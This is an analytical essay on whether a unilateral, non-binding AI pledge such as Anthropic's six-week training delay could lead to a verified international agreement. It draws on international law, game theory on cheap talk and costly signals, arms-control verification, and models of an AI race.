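# Can a unilateral, non-binding pledge lead to a verified international agreement on AI?

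## What a unilateral pledge is and what it would have to achieve

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, announced that it had put off the training of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), described the company's steps as "voluntary and unilateral", meaning that no law required them and no competitor had offered anything in exchange.

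To lead to a verified international agreement, a unilateral, non-binding pledge by a company or government would have to get rivals to match it and then to accept an agreement under which each side can check on the others. Researchers treat whether it can do this as an open question. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, lists "What unilateral mechanisms could reduce racing?" among its research questions, along with what a developer would give up by making different soft commitments. Its provisional answers include promising to share the benefits of AI and releasing information to build trust. It also acknowledges that the risk of war may not be large.

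### What training takes, and who the rivals are

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI systems of its time. Developers first pretrain it, using many thousands of specialised chips in data centres to process an enormous amount of text and other data and adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it operates. They then train it further, much of it through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process reinforces behaviour that scores well. The processing power used for this training is called compute.

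The journalist Barkha Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety work* that Anthropic moved dozens of technical employees, mostly from pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference (running the finished model), to safety and security projects, with more than 100 others to follow. The company also set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models to guard against theft, since anyone who copies the weights has the model without having paid to train it. A promise not to train covers the chips, buildings and people used in training, but the model they produce is a file that can be copied.

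The leading American AI developers include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and the leading Chinese ones include DeepSeek and Alibaba. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), posted on the discussion forum LessWrong, reproduces a passage in which Amodei says the American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. Amodei has an interest in those numbers, since he uses them to show how far six weeks sets him back. If they are roughly right, a company that held back alone for half a year could lose its place.

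According to *A Costly Illusion of Control* in The Cairo Review, American policy came to combine support for domestic companies pursuing artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most mental work) with an effort to slow China down, which began with the export controls of October 2022. Outsiders cannot easily tell how closely companies and states are linked, so foreign governments may believe the links are close even where they are weak. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites US military contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, with a ceiling of $200 million, and Chinese military researchers who treated Google DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo as a sign of American state power.

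Beijing might read a company's pledge as an American signal, but a company cannot commit Washington to anything or sign a treaty. Its government would have to take up the idea first, a step that a president's pledge would not require. Amodei seems to have this route in mind. He wants legislation at home and American coordination with China abroad. He rejects a complete halt as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

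### Unilateral, verified, non-binding

A unilateral pledge is a public promise by one party about its own conduct, made without a negotiated exchange. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) distinguishes unilateral commitments, which a single agent can carry out, from multilateral ones, which take effect only once several parties agree. Unilateral promises can be conditional. If each side promises to stop when the other does, the two promises can amount to a joint agreement, as the paper notes. But both sides also keep their word if neither ever stops, so one side has to stop first or the two have to agree on a date.

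An agreement is verified when its parties can check one another's compliance by means they have agreed on or at least tolerate, such as visiting inspectors or a state's own satellites and sensors, which arms controllers call national technical means. Verification is needed even when states want to cooperate. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes a future in which the great powers badly want to coordinate, but still identifies a reason to cheat: the gains from more capable AI go to whoever develops it, while the catastrophic risks fall on everybody. A government that considers those risks fairly low may keep racing even if it would have preferred that everyone stop.

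There is disagreement about how reliable verification must be. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that it could be far from perfect, because a race to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) is so dangerous that a state would break an agreement only if it believed another state was already doing so. This assumes that governments believe the race is that dangerous. A government that thought it could win safely would have a motive to cheat, and its rivals would want much better evidence of its behaviour.

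A non-binding pledge carries political weight but no legal obligation. However, the party making a pledge cannot settle on its own whether the pledge is binding.

### The Nuclear Tests judgment

On 9 May 1973 Australia and New Zealand each sued France at the International Court of Justice, the United Nations court for disputes between states, over French atmospheric nuclear tests in the South Pacific. France did not appear, saying that the Court plainly had no jurisdiction. In June 1974 the French president's office publicly announced in a communiqué that the current round of atmospheric tests would be the last. The president repeated this at a press conference in July, and the foreign and defence ministers followed in September and October. None of them was negotiating with Australia or New Zealand at the time.

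In *Nuclear Tests (Australia v. France)* (1974), the International Court of Justice held that these statements legally bound France. Australia had therefore already obtained what it sought, and the Court found that its claim no longer had any object, by nine votes to six according to the summary *Nuclear Tests Case (Australia v France)*. The judgment in New Zealand's case is essentially identical.

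The declarations were binding because France made them publicly and intended to be bound by them. No other state had to accept the promise, reply to it or give anything in return, and an official could make it orally or in writing. The judges based this on good faith, the same principle that obliges states to keep treaties. Other states may rely on such a declaration and insist that the state that made it respect it.

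Intent is the difficult part, since France had never said it was accepting a legal duty and had always maintained that its tests broke no law. The International Court of Justice inferred the intent from what officials said and the circumstances in which they said it, while accepting that promises limiting a state's freedom should be read narrowly. A French note to New Zealand in June had described the coming tests as the last "in the normal course of events". In October someone at the defence minister's press conference remarked that he had not used that phrase, and he agreed. The judges took his statement, together with the president's, to show that no such proviso remained, and added that France had not kept an arbitrary power to reconsider. The duty covered only what the statements promised, so France remained free to test underground.

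Australia, the complaining party, had read the same statements differently. Its attorney-general told the Senate that September that they fell far short of an undertaking and gave his country no legal protection. The Court still held France to them as a binding promise. *Word Made Law*, a law journal commentary, observes that the Court chose not to confront whether the tests were illegal. Finding a binding promise made that question easier to avoid, so a reader may suspect that the judges were generous in finding intent.

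By this reasoning, a president who declared publicly, specifically and without reservation that the country would not train models above some size might create a legal duty without meaning to. A proviso or an explicit way out would protect against this, but would give rivals less to rely on. The rule applies to states, not companies, though companies may still be liable under domestic law. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, notes that Anthropic had already disclosed its delay in the share prospectus it filed in October, where a false statement carries legal risk.

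Making a pledge legally binding would not let a rival see what is happening inside a data centre. Australia, by contrast, could tell without inspectors whether France was still testing nuclear bombs in the atmosphere.

### From a pledge to an agreement

For a pledge to lead to a verified agreement, the rival normally has to believe it, then reciprocate with a matching step, and finally both parties have to accept verification. Achieving one of these does not guarantee the next.

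In the usual account, a unilateral pledge must first be believed. Patell and Guest call a commitment credible when adversaries believe that its maker will uphold it. Anthropic's delay shows how little evidence a rival may have. Tech Trenches complains that nobody outside the company saw the original start date or will see the day training begins. Even a rival that fully believes the pledge may not reciprocate, and may instead treat the six-week delay as a chance to catch up. It may also reciprocate but go no further, which leaves two moratoria that each maker can end at will. Verification then raises further objections. Inspectors in a data centre might learn its owner's secrets, and companies are now building restricted clusters specifically to keep outsiders away from their weights.

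A government could accept an agreement with good enough checks without first believing the pledge, because verification exists for parties that distrust each other. In that case, the pledge would not have persuaded that government of its author's sincerity. It may have helped in some other way, for instance by showing what a workable limit would look like, but that is a separate claim that needs its own evidence.

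Even if rivals sign an agreement after a pledge, they might have signed without it, because a pledge and an agreement can share a cause, such as a frightening accident or a change in technology that makes restraint easier. France's foreign minister told the United Nations that France could stop testing in the atmosphere because its technology now allowed it to continue underground, so diplomacy was at most part of the explanation. Observers of AI could similarly mistake one slowdown for a response to another. RogerDearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, remarked that OpenAI had also had to slow down by about as much that autumn, because of its own safety problems.

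Timing alone cannot show that a pledge caused a rival to agree. Better evidence would be a record of what the rival planned before the pledge and of the reasons its officials gave one another afterwards. A pledge might also have sped up an agreement that was coming anyway, or shaped its terms. Either effect would matter, though less than producing an agreement that would not otherwise have happened.

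### Development pledges and neutrality pledges

A rival has to believe different things depending on what the other side has promised. A development pledge is a promise to limit, delay or forgo building some kind of AI system. It concerns present conduct, some of which leaves traces. *The Manhattan Trap* points out that, with current methods, a superintelligence project would require building data centres on a scale that national technical means would easily detect.

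A promise not to build new computing capacity is much easier to check than a promise to leave existing capacity idle for a while or use it for something else. A satellite can photograph a new data centre, but the photograph does not show which job the chips inside are running. Another commenter under the LessWrong post, Archimedes, wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent the following weeks on later stages of training anyway.

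A neutrality pledge is a promise not to use an AI advantage against other parties, or not to take a side in the competition to gain one, though the literature on AI has no settled definition of the term. In diplomacy, "neutrality" usually means staying out of other countries' wars, and it need not be unilateral. For example, Austria adopted permanent neutrality in 1955 after the Soviet Union made it a condition of signing the treaty that restored Austrian independence.

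The closest thing to a definition for AI is what Patell and Guest call restraint. They imagine that the United States might one day hold a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that it could get its way against every rival and keep that position indefinitely. Restraint means deciding not to threaten the survival of adversaries even then. They distinguish this from policies that would avoid the advantage altogether, such as preserving a balance of AI capabilities or never building superintelligence. Their definition is narrower than a neutrality pledge in one respect, because it would allow a country to bully its rivals as long as it didn't threaten their existence. It also doesn't cover a company or a third country that declines to take sides.

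Nobody can observe today whether a government will keep a promise like this, because it does not yet have the advantage it has promised not to use. The officials who later decide whether to keep the promise may have had no part in making it, and by then a rival that wrongly trusted them may be unable to respond. Patell and Guest are less pessimistic than this implies. Foreign governments may doubt that such an advantage is possible, or that the United States is about to gain it or would abuse it. A government with those doubts may need only some reassurance to hold back from a preventive attack. But the same reassurance may well not be enough to make it limit its own AI programme.

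### What the evidence can show

At the end of November 2026 there was no verified international agreement on AI development, so all the evidence on how a pledge might lead to one is indirect. Game theory can show what a rival would have to know and want before it made sense to believe a promise, but not what the leaders in Washington and Beijing actually want. Formal models of the AI race make the same reasoning more exact, but their results depend heavily on the payoffs their builders assumed. Experiments show how real people respond to promises and concessions, but the participants usually have far less at stake than a government and no officials to consult.

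The history of arms control is the most useful evidence on the whole sequence, because it includes both successful and failed attempts to get from a unilateral pledge to a treaty with inspections. But the cases are few, each had several causes, and a nuclear explosion is far easier to detect than a training run. Engineers can establish what a rival could check if it had access to chips or data centres, but whether a government would grant that access is a political question. The only direct evidence about AI comes from the pledges that governments and AI companies have already made. These pledges are recent, and they provide evidence mostly about whether anyone believed or matched them.

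## Game theory on when a rival should believe a pledge

When a rival promises to hold back on AI, a government has to judge whether the rival means it and whether holding back in turn would benefit its own country. Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. It analyzes both questions using payoffs, which are numbers for how much each party values each outcome. The conclusions follow from those numbers, and changing one of them can make a useful pledge worthless.

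### The prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game

Suppose two parties each decide whether to restrain their AI development or race, and neither can see the other's decision before making its own. The table shows what one party gets in each case. The rival faces the same payoffs.

| Outcome | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 4 | 4 |
| The party restrains alone | 0 | 0 |
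| The party races alone | 5 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 2 |

The games differ only in the payoff for racing while the rival holds back. In the prisoner's dilemma, a party does better by racing whatever the rival does. It gets 5 instead of 4 if the rival holds back, and 2 instead of 0 if the rival races. Both parties therefore race and get 2 each, though each would have got 4 if both had held back.

Farrell and Rabin (1996) explain in *Cheap Talk* why promises alone don't produce mutual restraint in a prisoner's dilemma played once. A party that has promised restraint still does better by racing, and so does its rival. Even a sincere and fully believed pledge therefore gives the rival no reason to match it.

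A pledge has better prospects in an assurance game, also called a stag hunt after a story about hunters who can catch a stag together or smaller game alone. Each side does better by restraining itself if its rival does the same (a payoff of 4 against 3), and by racing if its rival races (2 against 0). In *The Stag Hunt* (2003), the philosopher Brian Skyrms points out that a player's rational choice depends on what they believe the other will do, so a pledge that changes that belief can change the choice. *The Manhattan Trap* argues that a race to superintelligence is an assurance game.

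To see how much confidence the rival needs, let p be the probability that the pledging party will show restraint. The rival's average payoff is 4p if it shows restraint and 3p + 2(1 − p), which simplifies to 2 + p, if it races. Restraint is at least as good for the rival as racing only if 4p is at least 2 + p, so p has to be at least 2/3.

Mutual restraint and a mutual race are both Nash equilibria of the assurance game. A background paper for the 2005 Nobel Prize in economics defines a Nash equilibrium as a combination of strategies in which each player's strategy is the best answer to the others'. Two governments could therefore keep racing indefinitely even though each would prefer that both stop, because neither gains by stopping alone.

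The problem gets worse with more players. Suppose a company has four competitors, and any one of them can spoil the benefits of restraint by racing. Even if each restrains with probability 0.9, independently of the others, the chance that all four do is about 0.66, just under the threshold.

### How a pledge can change a belief

Suppose the rival is initially 40% confident that the pledging party is trustworthy, meaning that it will restrain itself rather than race. That is below the 2/3 threshold, so for now the rival races.

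Suppose that of 100 parties like this one, 40 are trustworthy and 60 are not. If half of each group pledges, 20 trustworthy and 30 untrustworthy parties do so, and a rival that hears a pledge should still be 40% confident (20 in 50) that the party is trustworthy. The same is true whenever both groups pledge at the same rate. But if trustworthy parties pledge with probability 0.9 and untrustworthy ones with probability 0.2, then 36 trustworthy and 12 untrustworthy parties pledge. A rival that hears a pledge should now be 75% confident (36 in 48), and restraint is its better choice.

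The rival should also lower its estimate that a party is trustworthy if that party does not pledge, from 40% to about 8%, because only 4 of the 52 parties that did not pledge are trustworthy.

How far a pledge should raise a rival's trust depends on how much more likely trustworthy parties are to pledge than untrustworthy ones. A rival who puts the probability that the other party is trustworthy at 0.4 should raise it to 2/3 only if trustworthy parties are at least three times as likely to pledge. For a rival who starts at 0.1, the ratio must be at least eighteen. These ratios are hard to explain if a pledge is cheap talk, meaning a party loses nothing by making or breaking it, because an untrustworthy party could then make the same promise.

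Farrell and Rabin think cheap talk can sometimes be informative. They describe a firm that has to place an applicant, Sally, in either a demanding or an undemanding job. If she would be unhappy in a job that didn't suit her, she has no reason to lie about her ability, so the firm can ask her and believe the answer. If the demanding job pays better and she wants it regardless of her ability, the firm learns nothing from asking.

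The economists Crawford and Sobel studied cases where the speaker would like to exaggerate, but only somewhat. They found that vague statements can then be believable when precise ones are not, and that the more the two sides' interests diverge, the vaguer the statements have to be. This is a problem for anyone hoping to move from a pledge to a verified agreement, which needs exact limits.

### Aumann's objection

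Aumann argued in 1990 that a rival learns nothing from a promise, even in the assurance game. In the payoffs above, a party that intends to race gets 3 if its rival restrains and 2 if its rival races too. It therefore wants the rival to restrain and will promise restraint as readily as an honest party would. Because both types pledge equally often, a pledge leaves the rival's belief at 0.4.

Farrell and Rabin reply by distinguishing two properties of a message. A message is self-signalling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true. It is self-committing if a speaker who thinks the listener believes it does best by keeping to it. They accept Aumann's point that a promise of restraint is not self-signalling in this game, but the promise is self-committing, because a party that expects the rival to trust it and restrain gets 4 by restraining and only 3 by racing. They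 therefore suspect that talk would help a good deal. As supporting evidence, they mention that antitrust law disapproves of competitors discussing prices, which would make little sense if talk could never help them collude.

This suspicion is unproven and does not refute Aumann's argument. The two sides differ mostly over how a speaker makes decisions. *Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (Charness 2000), an experimental test of the dispute, cites Farrell's earlier distinction between two cases. If a party decides what to do and then chooses what to say, Aumann's objection is compelling. If it speaks first and decides afterwards, the objection is less clearly right, because being believed may affect the party's decision.

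A company that has already bought the chips and scheduled the training run is close to the first case. A government that announces restraint while its ministries are still arguing about policy is closer to the second, and the announcement might help settle the argument. A rival will often be unable to tell which case it faces.

Farrell and Rabin suggest a way around the objection in a footnote about firms that invite each other to collude. The invitation would be self-signalling if cheating led to punishment that left the cheat worse off than if nobody had cooperated, because a party that planned to cheat would then prefer not to start.

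### Costly signals

If words don't distinguish trustworthy parties from untrustworthy ones, actions that require some sacrifice might. *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (Kydd, 2000) builds a theory of reassurance on this idea. It finds, as its central result, that trustworthy parties can reassure one another if they are willing to take more risks for mutual cooperation than untrustworthy parties are.

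The assurance payoffs show how a pledge that reduces its maker's payoff could distinguish trustworthy parties from untrustworthy ones. Suppose that without a believed pledge both sides race and each gets 2. A trustworthy party whose pledge persuades the rival to restrain itself gets 4, a gain of 2. An untrustworthy party that fools the rival and races anyway gets 3, a gain of 1. If making the pledge reduces a party's payoff by 1.5, only the trustworthy party gains from making it, so the rival can believe any party that does.

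But if the untrustworthy party values racing alone at 5, as in the prisoner's dilemma, it gains 3 by fooling the rival, so it would accept a loss of 1.5 to be believed. A loss above 3 would deter it, but would also deter an honest party, which gains only 2. This type of sacrifice doesn't work as a signal when a liar gains more from being believed than an honest party does.

Yoder and Haynes (2020) summarise a long argument in international relations about whether states can credibly show that their intentions are benign. Pessimists hold that states must assume the worst about each other, so even benign states end up in conflict. Others reply that a benign state should always be able to find a gesture that gives up enough to be credible but not so much that it is too risky to make. The arithmetic suggests that such a gesture is not always available. Whether it is depends on what the untrustworthy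 party stands to gain.

### Four kinds of cost

The political scientist James Fearon distinguished two kinds of costly signal in 1997, sunk costs and tied hands. In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2020), Quek found two more by asking when the signaler bears the cost and whether its size depends on what the signaler does later. The examples in the table apply Quek's categories to AI pledges.

| Kind of cost | When the party pays | Example for an AI pledge |
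|---|---|---|
| Sunk | Now, whatever it does later | Writing off a model it has already trained |
| Installment | Later, whatever it does | Funding a joint safety centre for ten years |
| Tied hands | Later, only if it breaks the pledge | Losing customers or votes over a broken promise |
| Reducible | Now, but it recovers the cost by keeping the pledge | A deposit held abroad and returned if it complies |

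Real signals usually mix these kinds of cost. Quek gives the example of an American nuclear base in an allied country, where building the base is a sunk cost and maintaining it is an installment cost. He warns that some installments are only as credible as the payer's willingness to keep paying. When Anthropic announced its six-week delay, most of the cost was still to come, and the company could have ended the delay early.

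Tied hands, unlike sunk costs, change what a party will want to do later. Suppose that in the prisoner's dilemma above, a party would lose 1.5 by racing after pledging not to. Racing alone would then bring it 3.5 instead of 5, which is less than the 4 it gets from mutual restraint. The prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance game for that party, which incurs the penalty only if it breaks its pledge.

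Fearon and Quek wrote mainly about threats. Quek recounts that during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Soviet military intelligence reported an order for American hospitals to prepare for casualties. This preparation was a reducible cost. The United States had already paid for something that would reduce its losses in a war, which made its threat to fight more believable. A promise of restraint needs the reverse, an expense that the party recovers by keeping the promise.

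Patell and Guest consider all four kinds of cost for an American pledge not to exploit a decisive AI advantage. They reject sunk and installment costs because, as in the earlier arithmetic, an aggressive state has even more to gain than a restrained one from being left in peace until it is dominant. It will therefore accept any such cost that the restrained state accepts.

Patell and Guest are also doubtful about tied hands. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the country gained by it, and a dominant state might no longer care what other governments thought. They see more promise in reducible costs, such as assets that a third party holds in escrow until the United States has kept its word. The assets would have to be worth more than the advantage gained by breaking the pledge. If an AI lead could bring about enormous economic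 growth, a sum that looks huge today might look trivial to a government deciding whether to forfeit it.

A pledge is also harder to believe because a state's intentions can change, either when a new president takes office or because power changes the person who gains it. Most signalling models assume that intentions stay fixed. But political change can also help bring about an agreement. According to New Books Network (2026), Jane Vaynman's book *Enemies in Agreement* argues that the uncertainty that comes with new leaders or social unrest can make arms control possible.

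### Osgood's small steps and Schelling's reciprocal measures

A party can send a series of smaller signals instead of relying on one large one. In *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), the American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a Cold War strategy called GRIT, short for graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction. He intended it for two sides that deeply distrusted each other and had no treaty to build on.

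Under GRIT, a government first announces that it intends to reduce tension through a series of steps. Before each step, it says publicly what it will do and when, and invites the other side to respond with a concession of its own choosing. It takes the step on schedule, whether or not the other side has promised anything in return, and in a form the other side can check. It continues the series for some time even if no response comes. The steps should involve some risk but never endanger the country's ability to defend itself or retaliate. If the other side reciprocates, the government takes larger steps. If the other side tries to exploit a concession, the government resists firmly enough to restore the earlier position, then resumes the programme.

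Psychologists have since tested the strategy on human subjects, and its logic can be described in terms of the rival's beliefs. If each small step is 1.5 times as likely to come from a trustworthy party as from an untrustworthy one, the first step raises the rival's confidence that the other party is trustworthy from 0.4 to 0.5. A second step raises it to 0.6 and a third to 0.69, which is just enough to make restraint worthwhile.

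This calculation treats each step as independent evidence, but a rival that has decided to deceive will fake every step that requires little sacrifice, so the second and third add little to the first. It would be more likely to give up as the steps required larger sacrifices, which is a good reason to increase them gradually. It matters just as much that the other side can check each step, because an announced concession that nobody can observe is cheap talk.

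In his 1960 essay *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization*, Schelling argued that states could practise arms control without a treaty, each restraining itself on the understanding that it would continue only as long as the other did. Such an arrangement can begin with one side's action and requires no ratification. Schelling argued that reciprocity, more than the legal text, gives each side its reason to hold back.

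If he was right, a unilateral pledge could succeed without leading to a verified agreement, because two rivals already practicing tacit restraint might see little need for one. But tacit restraint gives neither side a right to inspect, so it can cover only what each can already observe about the other.

### When a rival cannot see compliance

Parties have less reason to cheat in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, because a party that cheats now may lose the benefits of cooperation later. How well this deters cheating depends on the chance of getting caught.

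Suppose mutual restraint is worth C to each party in every period, and a race is worth zero. A party that secretly cheats gains an extra G in that period. Its rival detects the cheating with probability q and, if it does, ends cooperation for good. Each party values the future less than the present, so it multiplies the value of anything one period away by d, a number between 0 and 1.

A party that always complies receives C + Cd + Cd² and so on, which adds up to C/(1 − d). The part of this that still lies in the future is Cd/(1 − d), and that is what a cheat stands to lose. It loses it with probability q. Cheating therefore gains G and costs qCd/(1 − d) on average, and compliance pays if the cost is at least as large as the gain:

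q ≥ G(1 − d)/(Cd)

Cheating in every period instead of once leads to the same condition.

With d = 0.9 and C = 1, the future benefits of cooperation are worth 9. If cheating gains 3, the rival needs at least a 1/3 chance of detecting it, which moderately good intelligence might achieve. If cheating gains 10, the required probability is about 1.1, which is impossible. Even certain detection afterwards would not deter the cheat, because it would already have gained more than it could lose. Impatience also makes cheating harder to deter. A leader who thinks mostly about the next election might have d = 0.75, and then deterring a gain of 3 requires certain detection.

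A neutrality pledge looks very weak under this condition, because a decisive advantage is almost by definition a gain that no later punishment can match. A development pledge has a better chance if the forbidden project takes a long time and a rival can discover it before it produces any gain. A project that needed four periods, with a one-in-three chance of detection in each, would stay hidden to the end only about one time in five. Otherwise, the rival could respond before the cheat had gained anything, so warning time can matter more than the probability of detection in any one period.

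The condition also assumes that the rival never wrongly concludes that the pledge has been broken. In their 1990 book *Tacit Bargaining, Arms Races, and Arms Control*, the political scientist George Downs and the statistician David Rocke studied arms races in which each side sees the other's conduct imperfectly. Observation errors especially damage strict reciprocity, in which each side repeats what it thinks the other did last.

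Suppose both sides follow this rule and each has a 5% chance per period of mistaking restraint for racing. The first mistake comes after about ten periods on average. The side that made it races, the other side races in response, and the two keep taking turns retaliating. A second mistake during this exchange leads both to race at once. If neither ever mistakes racing for restraint, they never stop.

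A side can limit the damage from false alarms by reacting only to strong evidence or by limiting how long it retaliates. Osgood's advice to continue for a while without a response also helps. But forgiveness makes cheating easier to get away with. If false alarms end cooperation in 5% of periods, restraint is worth less, and an honest party gets less credit for its honesty. In the example where cheating gains 3, the detection probability needed to deter it then rises from 1/3 to about 0.53. A higher standard of proof reduces false alarms but lets more cheating through, while better sensors would reduce both errors.

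### Inspection that reveals too much

A state can allow inspections if a rival needs to see more, but states seldom do. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) examines why, using a model of a state that could arm itself and a rival that wants to be sure it doesn't. The first state can remain closed, which leaves the rival with its spies and satellites, or it can open itself to inspection. Inspection makes arming easier to detect, but it may also show the rival where the state's forces are and how to defeat them.

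An agreement then needs inspections that reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting state would rather attack or build up its own arms than keep the agreement. For example, if deterring cheating requires a 60% chance of detection, but inspections that achieve more than 40% would expose the inspected state to attack, no level of inspection will work.

Iraq is Coe and Vaynman's most striking case. It had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, though it planned to restart them after sanctions ended. It still obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them in its attempts to overthrow Saddam Hussein. Inspectors could therefore never reassure Washington that the weapons were gone, and Coe and Vaynman think this contributed to the 2003 war.

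Coe and Vaynman also examine the great powers between the world wars and the superpowers during the Cold War. They calculate that the arms races in their three settings account for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries. This figure measures the size of those arms races, not how much of the arming the trade-off caused. The detailed history is better evidence of the trade-off's effect. For instance, the most successful interwar limits covered large warships, which governments could count without inspecting each other.

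Their model gives a less bleak result for large gains. Coe and Vaynman find that if inspection does not reduce a state's security, states can always reach an agreement, however great the temptation to cheat. If the rival sees everything immediately, it responds to cheating as it would have without an agreement, so the cheat is no better off than if there had never been one. In the detection condition, by contrast, the cheat collects all of G before its rival reacts. Coe and Vaynman divide time into short periods and assume that a state can expect to make only modest progress in each. They also allow for missed cheating but not for false alarms. Whether their result applies to AI depends largely on how suddenly an AI advantage would arrive.

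The trade-off is mildest when the restricted activity is easy to recognise and takes place far from other secrets. AI often meets neither condition, since the same chips and models can serve hospitals, shops and armies. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, describe the wider dilemma of governments that want to limit military competition without giving up valuable civilian uses of the same technology. *The Manhattan Trap* uses their work to argue that controls on AI in general will probably fail but that controls on superintelligence could succeed, partly because a state could keep its largest training centres separate from the computers that run its military AI. That is plausible while training needs enormous sites, but would be less so if developers learned to spread training across many smaller ones.

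The trade-off exists because an inspecting state cannot bind itself not to exploit what it learns. A unilateral pledge not to exploit it could conceivably make openness safer, if the inspected state believed it. This would be a kind of neutrality pledge, with little to do with slowing down, and it would need its own costs or safeguards before anyone should rely on it.

### The real payoffs

All of these results depend on payoffs that somebody chose. The stag hunt in Farrell and Rabin has payoffs of 9, 0, 8 and 7, compared with 4, 0, 3 and 2 in the assurance game above, and a player needs to be 7/8 confident that the other will cooperate before cooperating itself. The payoffs in *The Manhattan Trap*, read in the way that fits its argument, require only 1/9. A government that saw a 0.4 chance of its rival cooperating should therefore race under the first set of payoffs and restrain itself under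 the second. Nobody has measured which set is closer to the payoffs Beijing or Washington faces.

Even in a laboratory, where the experimenter sets the payoffs in money, players may care about other things. Farrell and Rabin cite studies suggesting that people who play the prisoner's dilemma for moderate stakes behave as if it were an assurance game, because they like cooperating with someone who cooperates. Governments may not feel the same way about a decisive military advantage. A country's finance ministry, army and AI companies may also have different payoffs, and the resulting government policy may not maximise any of them.

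For AI, the most uncertain payoff is probably the one from racing alone. A government that believes it could control a superintelligence might value building one first above everything else, which would put it in a prisoner's dilemma with very high stakes. A government that expects to lose control would gain nothing from winning, and it might restrain itself without any promise from its rivals. Officials could move from one view to the other without trusting their rivals any more or less.

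A pledge might therefore work by changing how dangerous a rival thinks AI is. If a leading developer gives up months of progress because its own tests alarmed it, other governments may begin to take the danger more seriously. But a developer that only wanted its competitors to slow down would also say it was alarmed, so Aumann's objection applies to the warning as well as to the promise. Test results that a rival's own scientists could reproduce would be much harder to dismiss.

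## Models of the AI race and of pledges within it

Nobody has measured the payoff from racing alone, but researchers have worked out how large it would have to be for racing to make sense. They have also worked out how much a leading country would have to stake before others could trust it not to abuse its lead.

### Whether a race defeats its own purpose

*The Manhattan Trap* accepts the premises of people who want the United States to build superintelligence first, but argues that these premises are reasons not to race. The premises are that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, well informed and chiefly concerned with survival. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expects the owners of superintelligence to "wield complete dominance" over everyone else.

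If he is right, China and Russia would have to treat an American project as a threat to their existence, because it could take away their ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons. They would have a reason to attack data centres and chip factories before the project succeeded. The United States could avoid that risk only if its rivals failed to grasp what was at stake, if it kept an enormous project secret, or if its rivals thought they could win the race themselves. They would think so only if the race were close, in which case America might lose it.

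A system able to defeat a great power's army would also endanger its own makers if they lost control of it. If they kept control, a few people might be able to override American democracy. Each state is therefore better off if neither races, and would race only if it expected the other to.

This should trouble anyone who holds those premises, but its force depends on probabilities that the paper leaves open, including how likely a loss of control is. A president who put that chance at 1% and thought China would hesitate to bomb American data centres could accept both premises and still race.

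James Fearon, whose work on costly signals distinguished sunk costs from tied hands, rejects the premise that advanced AI would bring military dominance. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he argues that it will allow neither a reliable disarming strike nor a perfect defence against nuclear weapons. An attacker could never rehearse such a strike, and a defender could use decoys or keep its systems off computer networks. On his view, states have less to gain from racing and less reason to fear a rival that wins. Ordinary commercial and military competition would remain, and *The Manhattan Trap* does not claim to rule that out.

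Others think winning the race is worth too much for a unilateral pledge to help. According to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, David Sacks, formerly President Trump's chief adviser on AI, said that the United States was only six to nine months ahead of China and that every month counted. If winning is worth that much, the race is a prisoner's dilemma, and a pledge by one side only makes it easier for the other to win.

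### When a moratorium serves self-interest

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) fit both views into one model. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors hold positions at the Future of Life Institute, which in October 2025 called for a prohibition on superintelligence.

Two states each choose once between racing and pausing. If a state that raced wins, there is a 15% chance that it loses control and both states suffer a catastrophe. If a state that paused wins, there is no such risk. Pausing makes a state slower, although it may still win. The result depends on four quantities:

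- W is the winner's advantage. A state gets 1 if it wins safely and 1 − W if its rival does, so when W is 1 the loser gets nothing.
- C is the cost of a catastrophe, which gives both states −C. It can be greater than 1, meaning that the catastrophe is worse than victory is good.
- Δ is the leader's head start in capability.
- σ is the uncertainty about who will win. The smaller it is, the more surely the faster state comes first.

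Let L be a state's chance of losing if both make the same choice. For evenly matched states L is 1/2, and for the leader it is 1/(1 + e^(Δ/σ)), which shrinks as the head start grows. Let s be 0.85, the chance that a racing winner avoids catastrophe, and let B = (1 − s)/σ, which represents the advantage in speed from racing. If its rival pauses, a state does at least as well by pausing too when

C ≥ W(1 − e^(−B))L/(1 − s) − 1

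If its rival races, a state should pause anyway when

C ≥ sW(e^B − 1)L/(1 − s) − 1

For evenly matched states with W = 1 and σ = 0.1, these thresholds are about 1.6 and 8.9. Below 1.6, each state races whatever the other does, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. Above 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does. Between the two thresholds, the states are in an assurance game, and the same formulas show how confident a state must be that its rival will pause before it should pause too.

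| Cost of catastrophe (C) | Confidence needed before pausing |
|---|---|
| 1 | No level is enough |
| 2 | 79% |
| 3 | 48% |
| 5 | 20% |
| 10 | None |

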